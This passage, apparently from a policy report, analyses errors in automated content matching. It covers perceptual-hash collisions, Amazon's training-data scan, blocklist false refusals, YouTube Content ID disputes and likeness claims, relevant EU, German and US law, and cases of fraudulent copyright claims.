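Outsiders soon extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and tested it. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company, ran it on the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public research collection. Apart from exact duplicates, it found 595 pairs of pictures with the same hash. Nearly all were versions of the same picture, with differences such as a watermark or a lower resolution, so those matches were correct. Two pairs were errors, matching a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. All four pictures had plain backgrounds.

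Roboflow reported this as two errors in two trillion comparisons, but that counts each pair twice, so the rate was about two in a trillion. This is close to the p in the worked example, and Roboflow thought the function performed better than expected. A NeuralHash has 96 binary digits, and if each were the toss of a coin, two pictures would share a hash about once in 79 billion billion billion comparisons. The actual rate is vastly higher because real photographs have so much in common, so developers have to measure p instead of calculating it from the length of the hash.

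Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 after strong criticism, much of it about privacy, so there are no error figures from real accounts. Researchers have also learned to create false matches on purpose, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel do in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

### Amazon's scan of AI training data

Amazon uses hash matching to scan pictures and videos from the public web for known abuse material, and removes any matches before training its own AI models. In 2025, it also reported each match to NCMEC, about 1.1 million in all.

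In an April 2026 letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had later confirmed only 4,376 of 1,098,047 matches, a precision of 0.4%. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

In January, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning, which yields a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Despite this warning, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society took every report to concern known abuse material, a natural reading because the tool compared files with a database of known images. NCMEC had noticed that Amazon was unusual. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg, in remarks that MediaPost repeated, that other large companies that scanned their training data had together made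 only "a handful of reports".

A very small p could have produced this result. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items, and it has not disclosed the size of its list. If it scanned two billion items against 12.1 million hashes, the number NCMEC was sharing at the end of 2025, the false matches would imply a p of about one in 22 billion. Apple's measured rate of three in 100 million photographs would have produced about 60 false matches among two billion items, although Apple's list may have been much shorter.

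A loose threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it removed about one innocent item in 1,800, which is unlikely to make much difference to a model. A mistaken report to NCMEC does more harm, because it accuses somebody of a serious crime and takes up the time of people who could be looking for real victims. Amazon could have removed everything that matched and reported only what its reviewers had confirmed. Reviewing the matches would have been a large job but a feasible one, since the nine moderators who audited NCMEC's list made nearly 1.08 million separate decisions in under eight weeks.

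Amazon says it has since added filters that substantially reduce false positives. It has not published a new error rate, so we don't know whether most of its matches are now correct.

### What happens as a blocklist grows

The same arithmetic applies when a developer checks generated pictures against a blocklist of characters. Suppose a recogniser wrongly detects any given character in one innocent picture out of 100,000. With 1,000 characters on the list, the system will refuse up to 1% of innocent pictures, and with 10,000 characters, up to 10%. The actual share may be lower because the same picture can be mistaken for several characters. A drawing of a plumber in a cap might match both Mario and Luigi, but it would be refused only once.

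For a filter that looks for names in prompts, it makes little sense to use one p for the whole list. "Rumpelstiltskin" rarely means anyone else, while Mario is a common first name in Italy, and a filter that blocks "Frozen" to protect Disney's film will also stop someone who wants a picture of a frozen lake. If f is the share of all prompts that contain a particular name or phrase innocently, then

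expected false refusals ≈ N × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L)

where N is now the number of prompts, and there is one f for each of the L entries. A prompt that innocently contains two listed names counts twice, so this slightly overstates the total.

Suppose a developer receives 100 million prompts and blocks 10,000 names. Of these, 9,990 are so distinctive that each occurs innocently in only one prompt. The other ten are ordinary words or common names, and each occurs innocently in one prompt out of 10,000. The distinctive names cause 9,990 false refusals and the ten common ones cause 100,000, or about 91% of the total. Adding one more common name would cause another 10,000 false refusals, ten times as many as adding 1,000 distinctive names.

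In 2019, Apple Music masked a letter in titles by Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century composer, apparently because they contained the ordinary Latin word "cum" (Kazemi, 2025). The word means "with" or "when", so it is bound to appear in many Latin titles. Name filters in chatbots have similarly failed to distinguish between people who share a name.

A developer can find most names that often match innocent prompts before blocking anything, by searching for each new name in a sample of past prompts. In a sample of one million, each of the ten common names in the example would appear in about 100 innocent prompts, while most of the distinctive names would appear in none. Someone would have to read the matching prompts to see which were innocent, but 100 innocent matches are enough to show that a filter for "Frozen" must check more than the word itself.

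## How people dispute a match and what the outcomes show

A match error and an entry error look much the same to the uploader, whose video disappears or loses its advertising income to somebody else. Usually nobody investigates until the uploader complains, and on YouTube the person who made the claim is the first to review the complaint.

### The stages of a Content ID dispute

Suppose a guitarist uploads her own recording of a Bach suite and a record label's reference file matches it. YouTube notifies her of the claim, sometimes before she has published the video. She can leave the claim alone, take the music out or dispute it. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* accepts three kinds of reason: she has the necessary rights, an exception such as fair use covers the video, or the system made a mistake. If she disputes, the case can go through these stages:

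| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The label | 30 days | The label releases the claim, reinstates it, requests removal of the video, or does nothing and the claim expires |
| Appeal | The label | 7 days | The label releases the claim, requests removal, or does nothing and the claim expires |
| Removal request | YouTube checks that the request is valid | None stated | The video comes down and the channel receives a copyright strike |
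| Counter-notice | YouTube checks that the notice is complete, then the label must respond | 10 US working days | The video returns unless the label shows that it has taken legal action |
| Lawsuit | A court | Set by the court | The court decides who is right |

YouTube leaves both the dispute and the appeal to the label, explaining that it does not know who has licensed what and cannot rule on fair use. The label can reject a dispute simply by reinstating its claim, but to reject an appeal it has to make a formal legal request, and then sue if the guitarist sends a counter-notice.

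YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* also requires the guitarist to put her full legal name, address and telephone number in the notice, which YouTube passes on to the label. She must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and swear, under penalty of perjury, that she believes the removal was a mistake. To keep her details private, she can have a lawyer send the notice, but she may have to pay for this.

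If the label uses all the time it has, the process takes about seven weeks, not counting the guitarist's own delays or YouTube's checks. Claimants used to have 30 days to answer an appeal, but YouTube cut this to seven, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven*. If the claim blocks her video, she can also skip the first stage and appeal immediately, which YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* calls "escalate to appeal". This saves up to 30 days but may bring a strike sooner.

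How much of the money the guitarist can recover depends on how quickly she disputes the claim. If both sides want to run advertisements, YouTube holds the revenue during the dispute and pays it to whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes*, a dispute within five days of the claim covers all the revenue since the claim began. After five days, YouTube releases that money to the claimant and holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute. If her video earns $100 a day and she disputes the claim ten days after it arrives, about $1,000 has already gone to the label, even if she wins. The delay matters most for videos that attract most of their viewers in the first week.

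### The figures for 2025

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.66 million (0.35% of all claims). Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims, about one in 234,000, reached the stage at which the claimant had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those, at most about 100, led to a lawsuit.

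An uploader can win a dispute without anyone agreeing with them. YouTube's first copyright transparency report (2021) counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire, and the published totals do not separate the two. Most of the disputed claims in Berkowitz's Beethoven test expired. A label may let a claim expire because it knows the claim is wrong, or because the video has too few views to justify an employee's time.

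Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait counts as a result "in favor" of the uploader. It also notes that claimants evidently don't reject every dispute automatically, although many people believe they do. Both points are fair. The wait matters because a video about this week's news may be worthless by the time the claim on it expires.

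### Why the dispute rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to read 0.35% as the share of claims that are wrong. Some successful disputes, however, concern correct claims that expired, and many uploaders never dispute a wrong one. The first problem makes 0.35% too high and the second makes it too low. If u is the share of all claims that uploaders overturn, g is the share of those overturned claims that really were wrong, and d is the share of wrong claims that uploaders successfully dispute, then

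share of claims that are wrong = u × g / d

YouTube publishes enough to calculate u, but not g or d. The result depends heavily on both:

| Share of wrong claims successfully disputed (d) | If all overturned claims were wrong | If half were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 8.6% |

The audit by Bechtold and colleagues suggests that d is small. If 8.3% of claims were wrong, as in the earlier example based on the audit's error rates, 2025 had roughly 209 million wrong claims, and uploaders overturned at most about 4% of them. Even if the error rate were much lower, most wrong claims would have remained in place. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) describe disputes as the main way to correct inaccurate claims, including those based on expired copyrights.

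YouTube reads the low dispute rate more favourably. In its 2021 report, it put the rate at under 1%, acknowledged remaining errors, and said that the process gave uploaders "real recourse" because they won over 60% of disputes. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, argued instead that the same report showed overblocking to be real. Sixty per cent of the 3.7 million disputes in those six months is about 2.2 million claims that owners did not defend. That is a large number, though a small share of all claims, and neither figure covers uploaders who did not dispute.

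Some uploaders had little reason to dispute a claim. Most claims only redirect advertising revenue, and someone who uploads a video of a birthday party with a song in the background may never have expected to earn anything from it. Removals matter more to uploaders, who in 2025 challenged 9.9% of those made through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of the difference is because the web form attracts more false requests, but people also object more often when they have more to lose.

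Dispute rates are more informative when the claims being compared have similar consequences. In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed over 1% of the claims that owners made manually through Content ID, compared with fewer than 0.6% of automatic claims. This suggests that the manual claims were more often wrong, or at least more debatable.

### Fear of disputing

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, responded to YouTube's 2021 report with a different explanation for the low dispute rate, which is that creators are afraid. A dispute can lead to a removal request, a removal brings a strike, and a channel with three strikes may lose its account. People who make videos for a living can't reach the same audience anywhere else. One music reviewer told EFF about accepting every claim, and losing most or all of the direct income from the videos, to avoid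 spending months on disputes.

YouTube reported that about 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021 led to 38,864 removals, or roughly one in 95. If a creator disputed claims on 20 videos and each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one removal would be about 19%, and of three or more about 0.1%. The risks are not independent, though, if one label has claimed all 20 videos. People who disputed claims were also probably surer of their case than those who didn't, so a nervous creator cannot assume the same odds.

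*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines 135 videos in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. The creators described long and often ineffective appeals, and some advised cutting out claimed material or avoiding it altogether. Almost none proposed leaving YouTube. They criticised abuse of manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automatic claims, even though Content ID makes almost all the claims. Because the researchers selected videos containing complaints, the sample cannot show how common bad experiences are, but it helps explain why an uploader might edit a video instead of disputing the claim.

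Many of these creators also recommended complaining in public. In one recent case, a musician lost two appeals and got her video back only after a reporter contacted the claimant, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

A successful dispute may not remove the cause of the match. If the label releases its claim on the guitarist's Bach suite, the label's reference file is still on the list and can match another guitarist's recording. Facebook had the same problem with the Colombian police cartoon.

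YouTube has a separate process for reviewing the reference files themselves. Its staff and software look for files, or segments of files, that seem to be causing trouble, and ask the owner to review them. The owner can cut out the segment, withdraw the file or ask for another review. If the owner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it, whereas in an ordinary dispute it releases only the claim on the disputed video. YouTube could connect the two processes by sending a reference file for review once its owner has let several disputes about the same segment expire. YouTube doesn't explain exactly what makes a file suspicious, so it may already do this.

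### Disputes about faces and voices

YouTube also has a likeness detection tool that lets people search for imitations of themselves. It is more like a generator's blocklist than Content ID is, because it looks for a person who could appear in any setting, saying or doing anything.

To enrol, a person gives YouTube a government identity document and a short video of their face, and the video becomes a reference for the search. YouTube says the software scans each new upload once for the faces of everyone enrolled. The tool reached politicians and journalists in a pilot in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Celebrities became eligible in April, even without a channel, and YouTube opened the tool to adults generally in May, as Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported.

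Unlike a Content ID match, a face match does nothing to the video by itself. The enrolled person reviews the video and decides whether to request its removal, because the software may correctly recognise someone in unaltered footage. YouTube then decides under its own privacy rules, which require a realistic altered or synthetic likeness and make allowance for parody and satire. YouTube says it cannot judge fair use in a copyright dispute, but it has to make a rather similar judgement here.

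In August 2026, YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader could dispute a likeness claim (PPC Land, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, 2026). Most of them would also make sense for a user disputing an image generator's refusal to make a picture of Mario.

| YouTube's ground | What a reviewer has to decide | Similar complaint about a refused picture |
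|---|---|---|
| The claimed content doesn't appear | Whether the face or voice is that person's | The picture shows a different plumber |
| Explicit consent | Whether the person gave documented permission | Nintendo has licensed the picture |
| Parody, satire or public interest | What the video is for and how it uses the likeness | The picture makes fun of the game |
| The content is not altered or made with AI | Whether the recording is genuine | None, because AI makes all the generator's pictures |

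The first ground for dispute is a match error, such as flagging a video of somebody who merely looks like a famous actor. A reviewer can settle most of these disputes by comparing faces. Consent is harder to check because the evidence is outside the video, and parody is harder still because two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a video qualifies.

None of the four grounds covers errors in the entry itself. YouTube may not need such a ground for faces, since it checks identity documents when people enrol and a face, unlike a copyrighted work, does not enter the public domain after 95 years. A blocklist of characters would need one. The teacher in Boston who wants a drawing of Winnie-the-Pooh from the 1926 book has no consent from Disney, is not making a parody, and agrees that the picture shows Pooh, but objects that the entry covers too much.

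A refused user also has less to show a reviewer. An uploader can point to the blocked video, but if a generator blocks a request at the prompt, there is no picture, and the reviewer has to guess from a few words what the model would have drawn. The developer could let the reviewer generate the picture privately, but if the developer had erased Mario from the model's weights, this would require a saved copy of the original model.

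A likeness claim can block a video completely, with no option to share the revenue instead. It does not bring a strike, so the uploader risks less by disputing it. Labelling the video as AI-generated is no defence, because telling viewers that a face is fake does not mean the person shown agreed to its use. In its August announcement, YouTube gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and did not say whether a person would review each one. YouTube has not published the share of likeness disputes that succeed, so there is no figure to compare with the 67% for Content ID.

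On 4 December 2026, YouTube began extending the tool to singing voices. Diab (2026) explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that it looks for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. Voice matching is likely to cause some awkward disputes. If the software mistakes a tribute band singer who has learned to sound like a star for an AI imitation, the singer will have to show how they made the recording. Video of the session or the original studio files would help, but an amateur who sang into a phone may have neither.

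### What European law requires

YouTube designed its dispute processes partly around the law, which differs a good deal between Europe and the United States. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it makes best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that owners have identified. In practice, large platforms need some form of matching to keep those works out. The same article forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies, and requires a complaints process in which people review decisions to block.

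Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the main filtering duties, arguing that they would lead platforms to block lawful speech. The Court upheld the duties in April 2022, but held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. Platforms also do not have to block uploads that they could identify as unlawful only by making their own legal assessment. The Court treated complaints as an additional safeguard, so a platform cannot justify a careless filter by offering appeals.

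This is a problem for any system that blocks on a match alone, because software can detect that a video contains 40 seconds of a film but not whether the uploader is reviewing it. The ruling helps less with most Content ID claims, because they leave the video up and redirect its revenue.

Germany's platform copyright law, in force since August 2021, puts these principles into numbers. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other content, and either counts as minor use or carries the uploader's statement that a legal exception applies. Up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, or an image of up to 125 kilobytes counts as minor if the uploader makes little or no money from it. Images are exempt from the half limit because half a photograph is seldom useful.

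These uploads generally stay online while the platform considers the owner's complaint, which it must decide within a week. If a film critic in Berlin posts a two-minute review with a 12-second clip, the review stays up while the platform decides. Under Content ID, a similar video could be blocked for 30 days while the studio considers a dispute, or for seven if the critic escalates. As an exception, German law lets a trusted owner have an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and leaving it up would do significant economic harm.

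The German limits work because someone can count seconds or kilobytes. No comparable measure exists for how much of Mario a new drawing uses. A developer could still let users declare that they want a parody, and could check a sample of those declarations.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge many decisions to remove or restrict content before certified dispute bodies, which are separate from both the platform and the claimant. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

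Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, reported an even higher rate in 2025, overturning more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. The overturned decisions included cases it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Platforms, like record labels, sometimes lose because they do not respond. These rates are also weak evidence about ordinary moderation, since very few users take a case this far and those who do probably feel strongly that the platform was wrong.

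### Removal within 48 hours in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent.

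The speed is easy to justify because an intimate picture can spread widely in two days, and taking it down later does not make people forget it. If the victim had to wait 30 days for the uploader to answer, as the guitarist may have to wait for the label, most of the harm would already have happened.

The Act has no counter-notice process, however. If someone sends a false request about a lawful picture, the person who posted the picture can use any appeal the platform offers but has no right under the Act to get it back. The platform also has a strong incentive to remove the picture, because the Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that ignores valid requests, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is generally protected from legal claims. A small company with two days to decide will probably remove most doubtful pictures.

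Allowing a counter-notice need not have delayed removal. The platform could take the picture down within 48 hours, then let the uploader show a reviewer evidence of consent while the picture stayed offline. An adult performer could show a signed release, for example. The review would have to protect the victim's identity, because passing names and addresses between the parties, as YouTube does, would be dangerous here.

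The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which in practice means adding the picture's hash to a matching list. A mistaken request can therefore affect everyone else who has posted the same picture, and the Act gives none of them a way to challenge the entry.

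## False ownership claims and misuse by claimants

A dispute can resolve an honest mistake fairly well, because the claimant only has to look at the video again, but it is much less effective against a claimant who already knew the work belonged to someone else. Some people claim other people's songs to collect the advertising revenue. Others try to remove a competitor's pages or a journalist's reports, and some companies send so many claims that they can hardly know which are false.

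### Collecting royalties on other people's songs

Jose Teran and Webster Batista received about $23.4 million by falsely claiming to own more than 50,000 songs, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). Teran admitted that they had created a company, MediaMuv, to make the claims.

TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer* reported that Batista described finding Latin American music that was not yet earning money on YouTube and claiming it. If nobody else had claimed a song, there was no competing entry to alert YouTube. People whose videos contained the music received claims, but they knew that the song wasn't theirs and could not easily tell MediaMuv from a real label. The musicians who were losing the money would have received a notice only if they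 had uploaded the song themselves.

MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID and went through an approved company, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. Such an intermediary is best placed to ask for contracts, but it often takes a share of what it collects and so has little reason to ask awkward questions. When a royalties company raised doubts, Teran emailed back that they could continue the discussion "in front of a federal judge", New Times Broward-Palm Beach reported. By January 2018, a Twitter account was publicly calling the two men content thieves. A grand jury indicted them in November 2021.

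Both pleaded guilty. Teran went to prison for 70 months and Batista for 46. The court also ordered them to pay $3.3 million to artists, about 14% of what they had taken, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

False claims can also be harder to classify as fraud or error. In the audit of Content ID, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 790 recordings of public-domain classical music that nobody should have claimed, and received 417 claims. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of them, twice as many as the next. Its entries misidentified composers, for example by listing a piece by Haydn as Bartók's. The researchers consider this consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright over works that are free to use. Careless records could also explain the wrong names, though random mistakes would probably not be so concentrated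 in one claimant.

### Removing a competitor's pages

A claimant can request removal through the notice procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The law protects a search engine or platform from liability for infringing material if, among other conditions, it quickly removes what a valid notice identifies. A valid notice must include a signature, a statement of good faith and an assurance, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorized to act for the owner. The platform does not have to verify any of this.

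Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who live in Vietnam, used false takedown notices to remove rival T-shirt sellers from Google's search results. They and their associates allegedly used at least 65 Google accounts to target more than 117,000 web pages, and Google suspected them of targeting another half a million. They allegedly pretended to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Philadelphia Eagles, and claimed rights to a "Pharmacy Technician" T-shirt in Elon Musk's name. They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. A YouTube video that Google linked to Nguyen advertised fake complaints as a way to reach the top of the search results in three minutes.

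Between August and December 2022, the group reported more than 35,000 pages belonging to one large retailer. Google estimated that the scheme cost the retailer and its sellers over $5 million in revenue, and cost Google itself between $2 million and $3 million.

Anyone who read "this is funny game" would have been suspicious, but Google was receiving requests against more than 600 million pages a year and reviewed them with both people and software. It mainly checked that notices were complete, and complete ones were likely to lead to removal. Google also risked losing its legal protection if it was slow to act on a genuine notice.

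The defendants in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) never appeared in court. On 27 September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment and permanently barred them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. Google had asked for no money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. Nobody tested the allegations at a trial, and the order will be hard to enforce against people in another country who have already used dozens of accounts and false names.

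### Silencing reporters

In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the entire channel of Monitori, a Georgian investigative news outlet, after three accounts filed copyright claims against three of its videos. The videos covered the luxury handbags of a politician's wife, sanctioned judges, and a tax change that benefited a businessman with links to the government.

A Monitori reporter wrote to one of the claimants, posing as a customer. He confirmed that he had taken down the channel and said he charged between $3,000 and $5,000. He said he did not know who had ordered the takedown because the request had come through another vendor. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 a video. YouTube later restored the channel, according to *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) by OCCRP, the investigative journalism network to which Monitori belongs. By then,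 Facebook had removed Monitori's page over another false claim. It restored the page after the outlet objected.

The buyer silenced the channel for a few days, which can be long enough to matter before a vote or a court hearing. YouTube's check failed in two ways. YouTube accepted ownership claims over videos Monitori had made, and its rule on repeated strikes removed everything else on the channel after three bad notices.

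It isn't always clear whether a claimant means to suppress anything. Channel 781, a citizen journalism channel in Massachusetts, lost its account after WCAC, a local community television station, sent notices about its use of the station's footage. In a brief for the channel, EFF (2025) argued that this silenced the channel just before an important election. WCAC argued that it had honestly believed the videos infringed its copyright.

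### Claims that nobody checks

Copyright owners often pay other companies to find copies and report them. Some of these companies seem to earn more by reporting more, whether or not the reports are correct. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, processed 838 unusable reports from one of them, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. The reports concerned material that Automattic did not host, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had explained this. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic describes the reports as AI-generated and suspects that Enforcity's pay depends on how many it sends.

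In this case the platform's check worked, but its staff spent time on 838 baseless reports. Google Search received requests against more than five billion web addresses in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Google took no action on about 3% of them, or roughly 150 million, including some reported by mistake, such as Wikipedia entries, dictionaries and government websites. Google spots such mistakes more reliably when the site is well known. The largest sender, which reported 3.2 billion addresses, has a good record because it concentrates on a small set of pirate sites, so a high volume of claims does not necessarily mean the sender is careless.

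The claimant in the musician Samantha Shokin's case was probably careless, although its motives remain unclear. During the pandemic she recorded a 50-second version of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song, and later put it on YouTube, where it reached 125,000 views. In 2026 she discovered that Loopmasters, which sells sound samples to music producers, had included her recording in one of its packs. DJs had used her voice in dozens of tracks, one of which had more than four million views. Loopmasters apologised and agreed to pay her royalties.

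In October, YouTube took down a musician's original video and put a strike on her channel because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the video. Gault (2026) reported the case for the technology news site 404 Media in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*. Media Nov's website dates the company to 1996, but Novaknown pointed out that the Irish company register shows its owners incorporated it in October 2025. The company runs 500 YouTube channels, and those that 404 Media examined contained AI-generated pictures and repetitive electronic music. It also sells automated removal requests and says its AI can recognise clients' music across platforms.

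Shokin sent YouTube two counter-notices. YouTube rejected both, writing in its last reply that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason", and told her to contact the copyright holder. As a result, Media Nov never had to either sue or lose the claim. Neither Shokin nor Loopmasters could get an answer from Media Nov, which later blamed its spam folder.

Media Nov replied after 404 Media got in touch. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), it asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership, then withdrew the request a few minutes later, explaining that the video had "not generated revenue or received views". It also said it was not giving up any rights and intended to take legal action over the song. YouTube restored the video about a day later.

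Media Nov had mentioned Philip Koutev, a composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. An arrangement of a folk song can have its own copyright, so the argument was not absurd. But Media Nov did not identify the work in its catalogue behind the request. A plausible explanation is that its software matched her recording with a newer track that sampled her voice. The match would then have been correct, but Media Nov would have wrongly claimed ownership of the original recording.

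YouTube's screening of counter-notices made matters worse for uploaders facing false claims. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices to the claimant and rejected 75.8%. Many deserved rejection, since an uploader who writes "I gave credit to the copyright owner" has not shown permission to use the work. But a rejected uploader who does own the work has few other options, and most can't count on getting a reporter's attention.

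### The argument for limiting access

YouTube's best evidence for restricting its tools comes from removal requests made through its public web form. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership". Attempted abuse was more than ten times as common there as in YouTube's other removal tools, which fewer people can use, according to TorrentFreak. An earlier breakdown by YouTube, for the second half of 2023, shows the same pattern:

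| Tool | Requests judged abusive |
|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match | 0.96% |
| Enterprise web form | 0.00% |

One bad reference file can cause thousands of claims, so even a fraction of the abuse seen on the web form would do far more damage in Content ID. People who abuse a restricted tool also risk losing access to it, whereas someone who has abused a public form can come back under another name.

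The figures count only the abuse that YouTube caught, so Media Nov's request, which YouTube granted, would presumably appear as an ordinary removal. The table also compares only tools for removing videos. It does not measure false claims to revenue in Content ID, so its percentages would be the same even if MediaMuv had claimed all 50,000 songs.

Restricting access also leaves many small creators without protection. When Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded copyrighted recordings of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of those from major labels and 58% of those from other labels. The gap was widest for obscure music. YouTube's rules don't explain the whole gap, because some small labels decide the system isn't worth the fees and the work. But those that do want access must often go through an intermediary, which is also how MediaMuv got it.

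Arnórsson and colleagues suggest separating the ability to find copies from the power to act on them. More small owners could see where their music appears, but YouTube would require stronger proof before letting them collect revenue or block videos. This seems better than opening Content ID to everyone or leaving it as it is. An independent guitarist could find copies of her recordings without gaining the power to take money from other people's, though YouTube would have to pay for checking the proof. Intermediaries would also need audits, since one that never asks for contracts would defeat the purpose of restricting access.

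### Penalties for false claims

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing is liable for the damage, including legal fees. Both the uploader and the platform can sue, but they seldom win, mainly because the misrepresentation must be knowing. In a case about a home video of a dancing toddler, a US appeals court held that the sender must actually know that the notice is false, so a sincere belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable.

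Channel 781 lost on this point. The court noted that the person who assessed the videos for WCAC had read about fair use, watched a short YouTube video on it and tried to distinguish permitted from unpermitted uses. The court considered this enough, saying that section 512(f) does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis", as EFF reported.

This standard favors careless claimants, because a company that sends notices without opening the pages knows very little about them. Courts have become more willing to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, according to *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. That would help more against a company like Enforcity, which kept sending reports after Automattic had explained the mistake, than against one making the mistake for the first time.

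The successful cases tend to be unusual. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes how the games company Bungie won against a man who admitted that he had no authority to send his notices and had "gravely messed up". Other plaintiffs win because the defendant does not appear in court. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, also on Goldman's blog, describes a plaintiff that lost even though the defendant did not appear, because the plaintiff had not alleged that Amazon relied on the false statement.

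A court order may not stop wrongful takedowns. Invisible Narratives publishes Skibidi Toilet, an animated series whose YouTube channel has over 18 billion views. It accused another company, Next Level Apps, of obtaining copyright registrations by fraud and using takedown notices to take over the series. YouTube blocked a season of the show. In February 2025, a court found evidence that Next Level had neither created the series nor owned its characters, and temporarily barred it from sending more notices. Next Level later agreed to withdraw its old notices but missed one, and in October YouTube acted on it, taking an episode offline for 57 days. *Big YouTube Channel Gets TRO Against Being Targeted by DMCA Copyright Takedown*, on Goldman's blog, reports that the court found Next Level in contempt but ordered it to pay only legal fees and costs.

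German law is stricter. Under Germany's platform copyright law, anyone who deliberately or negligently demands that a platform block another person's work, or a public-domain work, must compensate both the platform and the user. A company that had never listened to Shokin's recording would find it harder to deny negligence than knowledge. The platform must also exclude repeat offenders from its blocking procedures for a reasonable period. After an abusive request about a public-domain work, it must do its best not to block that work again. This last duty goes beyond penalising the claimant by dealing with the entry itself.

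Under a more general rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. This can work against a reporting company that sends hundreds of notices under its own name, but it does little to stop someone who sends them from 65 accounts.

Identity checks would help there. Google could have stopped the T-shirt sellers from posing as Amazon by asking for proof of identity, and a court order is more useful against someone whose name and address are known. YouTube already requires uploaders to give these details in a counter-notice, and it would be fair to verify the claimant's details just as carefully. But a verified identity does not prove ownership. MediaMuv was a real company run by real people, and Next Level had registrations for a series that, on the court's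 evidence, it did not own.

A platform could also take a deposit with each claim and keep it if the claim turned out to be false. Small deposits might discourage careless bulk claims: at $5 each, Enforcity's 838 reports would have cost it $4,190. They would hardly affect someone who charges $3,000 to remove a channel with three requests. If YouTube caught half of such requests, each deposit would have to be $2,000 for the expected loss to equal the fee:

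3 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $3,000

A musician with three stolen songs would then have to put up $6,000 to get them taken down, which is plainly too much.

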